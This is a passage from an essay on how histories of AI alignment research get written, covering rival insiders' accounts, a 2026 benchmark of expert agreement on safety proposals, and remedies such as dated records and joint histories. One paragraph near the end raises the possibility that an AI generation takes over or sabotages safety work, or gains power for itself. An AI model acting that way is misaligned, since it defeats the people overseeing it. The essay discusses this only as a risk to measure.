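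Marks's comments are similarly mixed. The comment that accuses Ngo of falling for a trap also calls some of Christiano's arguments for speeding up AI progress "bad or half-baked in retrospect". In it, Marks offers to rethink a career at Anthropic if a careful analysis shows that earlier work of the same kind made things worse. Wentworth accepts that Alice was right to see no progress on her hard problem, and Christiano has admitted misjudging how soon debate would become interesting. The early contributor to agent foundations, who is not in the table, also speaks against his own field when he doubts its relevance to present AI systems.

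Wei Dai's explanation is the most even-handed, since he blames a general human weakness at strategy and philosophy, which he attributes to MIRI as readily as to Open Philanthropy. But a weakness that everyone shares can't explain why one agenda grew while another shrank, so a historian who accepts Dai's view still has to look for something that differed between the two.

### How often experts agree about alignment research

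Lakatos's test of methodologies relies on leading scientists' judgments about which work was good. Schindler points out that scientists seldom publish such judgments, so Lakatos seems to infer them from what scientists chose to work on. This is tolerable in physics, where almost everyone agrees that Newton's theory was a great achievement. But if historians of alignment took the number of people working on RLHF as proof that experts thought it good, they would be assuming, without checking, that those people had not come for the salaries.

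Asking the experts directly gives a discouraging result. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark for whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. To collect human judgments for it, they recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers, working in two pairs, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with their partner. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

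Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not help overall, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, a figure based on 65 comparisons.

| Which judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
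| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final benchmark of 92 pairs, where scores also had to differ by at least two points | 77% |
| The 50 of those pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |

Baig and colleagues compare AI models' scores with the 77% figure, but they built the benchmark from the clearest cases, so the figure is a poor measure of how often experts agree in general. AI models can't yet provide neutral judgments either. The best one tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels 60% of the time.

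*TASTE* may understate how much alignment researchers could agree on. Proposals that answer the same question may be of similar quality, which leaves little difference to agree on. A commenter on the study calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion, and the timetable in the paper supports this. Discussion transcripts show that some disagreements came from misreading. Finished work is also easier to judge than a plan.

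In another respect, the study probably overstates agreement. All ten researchers did empirical work, came from two organizations and judged only empirical proposals. The disputes in the histories are between people who doubt one another's whole approach, so a panel that included agent foundations researchers would probably have been more divided. Some of the ten researchers' disagreements were also about substance, such as how well a technique would work. Astronomers could check Le Verrier's predictions with a telescope, but much alignment research concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, so its critics and defenders can both keep expecting to be proved right.

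### Whether a stake makes a history false

A history can be accurate even if its author has a stake in the outcome. Flynn, for example, had a cause, and his data were good. But readers learn less from the word of an author with a stake, because some such authors would give the same explanation whether or not it was true.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an agenda declined for lack of money. A supporter of that agenda blames money. Supporters would do so 90% of the time if it were true, and 80% of the time if it were not, because it is a comfortable explanation. After hearing it, the reader should raise the estimate only to 53%:

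(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

If one of the agenda's rivals says the same thing, and rivals would admit it only 40% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise to 89%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why Ngo's agreement that Christiano was right about gradual progress is stronger evidence than praise from Christiano's colleagues.

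This discount applies much less to documents than to an author's opinion about causes. A grant page with a date and an amount is equally good evidence whoever cites it. Insiders also know where the documents are and what happened in undocumented meetings, so a history written without their help would miss a good deal.

Outsiders have no agenda in alignment, but they make other mistakes. In *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby listed Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling that began with GPT-2. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it. Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build ever larger models. Ngo thinks this ignores the steady fall in the cost of computing, and that Hao often tries to score points against the technology industry. Yet both journalists concluded that work done in the name of safety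 had helped drive the race. Ngo takes their agreement seriously. It is useful support for a claim that Ngo has reasons to like, but it is not fully independent, because both relied on interviews with participants.

### Making partisan histories more useful

The easiest remedy is to ask the same questions about both sides, as the symmetry principle requires. Ngo partly does this by refusing to treat anyone's stated motives as authoritative, including Ngo's own.

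Dated records help because hindsight tends to distort memory. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy published a report that pointed to shorter timelines than its best-known earlier forecast. In the replies to Yudkowsky's post, an engineer who had worked on the report wrote that its basic model was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021. That is good evidence that the staff did not adopt the view because of ChatGPT, but it does not explain why the report appeared when it did. A cynic could suspect that the staff had waited until such views were respectable, though another respondent thought that a large, badly run organization could never have changed its policy in two months.

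Ngo recommends that people record the beliefs on which a decision depends, and later admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or say publicly that their reasons have changed. Amodei, for example, could have written down early on whether Anthropic meant to avoid advancing AI capabilities. Employees and outsiders would then have had something to hold the company to when it began releasing leading models. Ngo thinks individuals should do this because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement.

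A prediction is useful only if it can be shown to be wrong before it is too late to act. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help researchers make the next one safe, provided that no generation takes over or sabotages the work. Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close a takeover is, so supporters could keep saying that the plan was working until it failed. A fair test would need an earlier sign of failure. Ngo suggests asking whether AI systems are gaining more power for themselves than people gain by using them, but nobody has yet said how to measure that.

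The most demanding remedy is for opponents to write a history together. This may not bring them closer to agreement, since *TASTE* found that talking in pairs did not make the researchers agree more overall, but a joint history doesn't have to end in agreement. Ngo and Marks could start with the events both accept, such as who worked on RLHF, what the experiments found and when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each could then write a separate explanation and say what evidence would count against it. They have already begun to do something like this in the comments. Marks accepted that practical alignment work had sped up commercial AI and asked for a more careful estimate of the good that work had done. Ngo declined, saying that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise and that the more important question was how far people had been rationalizing. To write a joint history,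 they would first have to decide which of those two questions it should answer.
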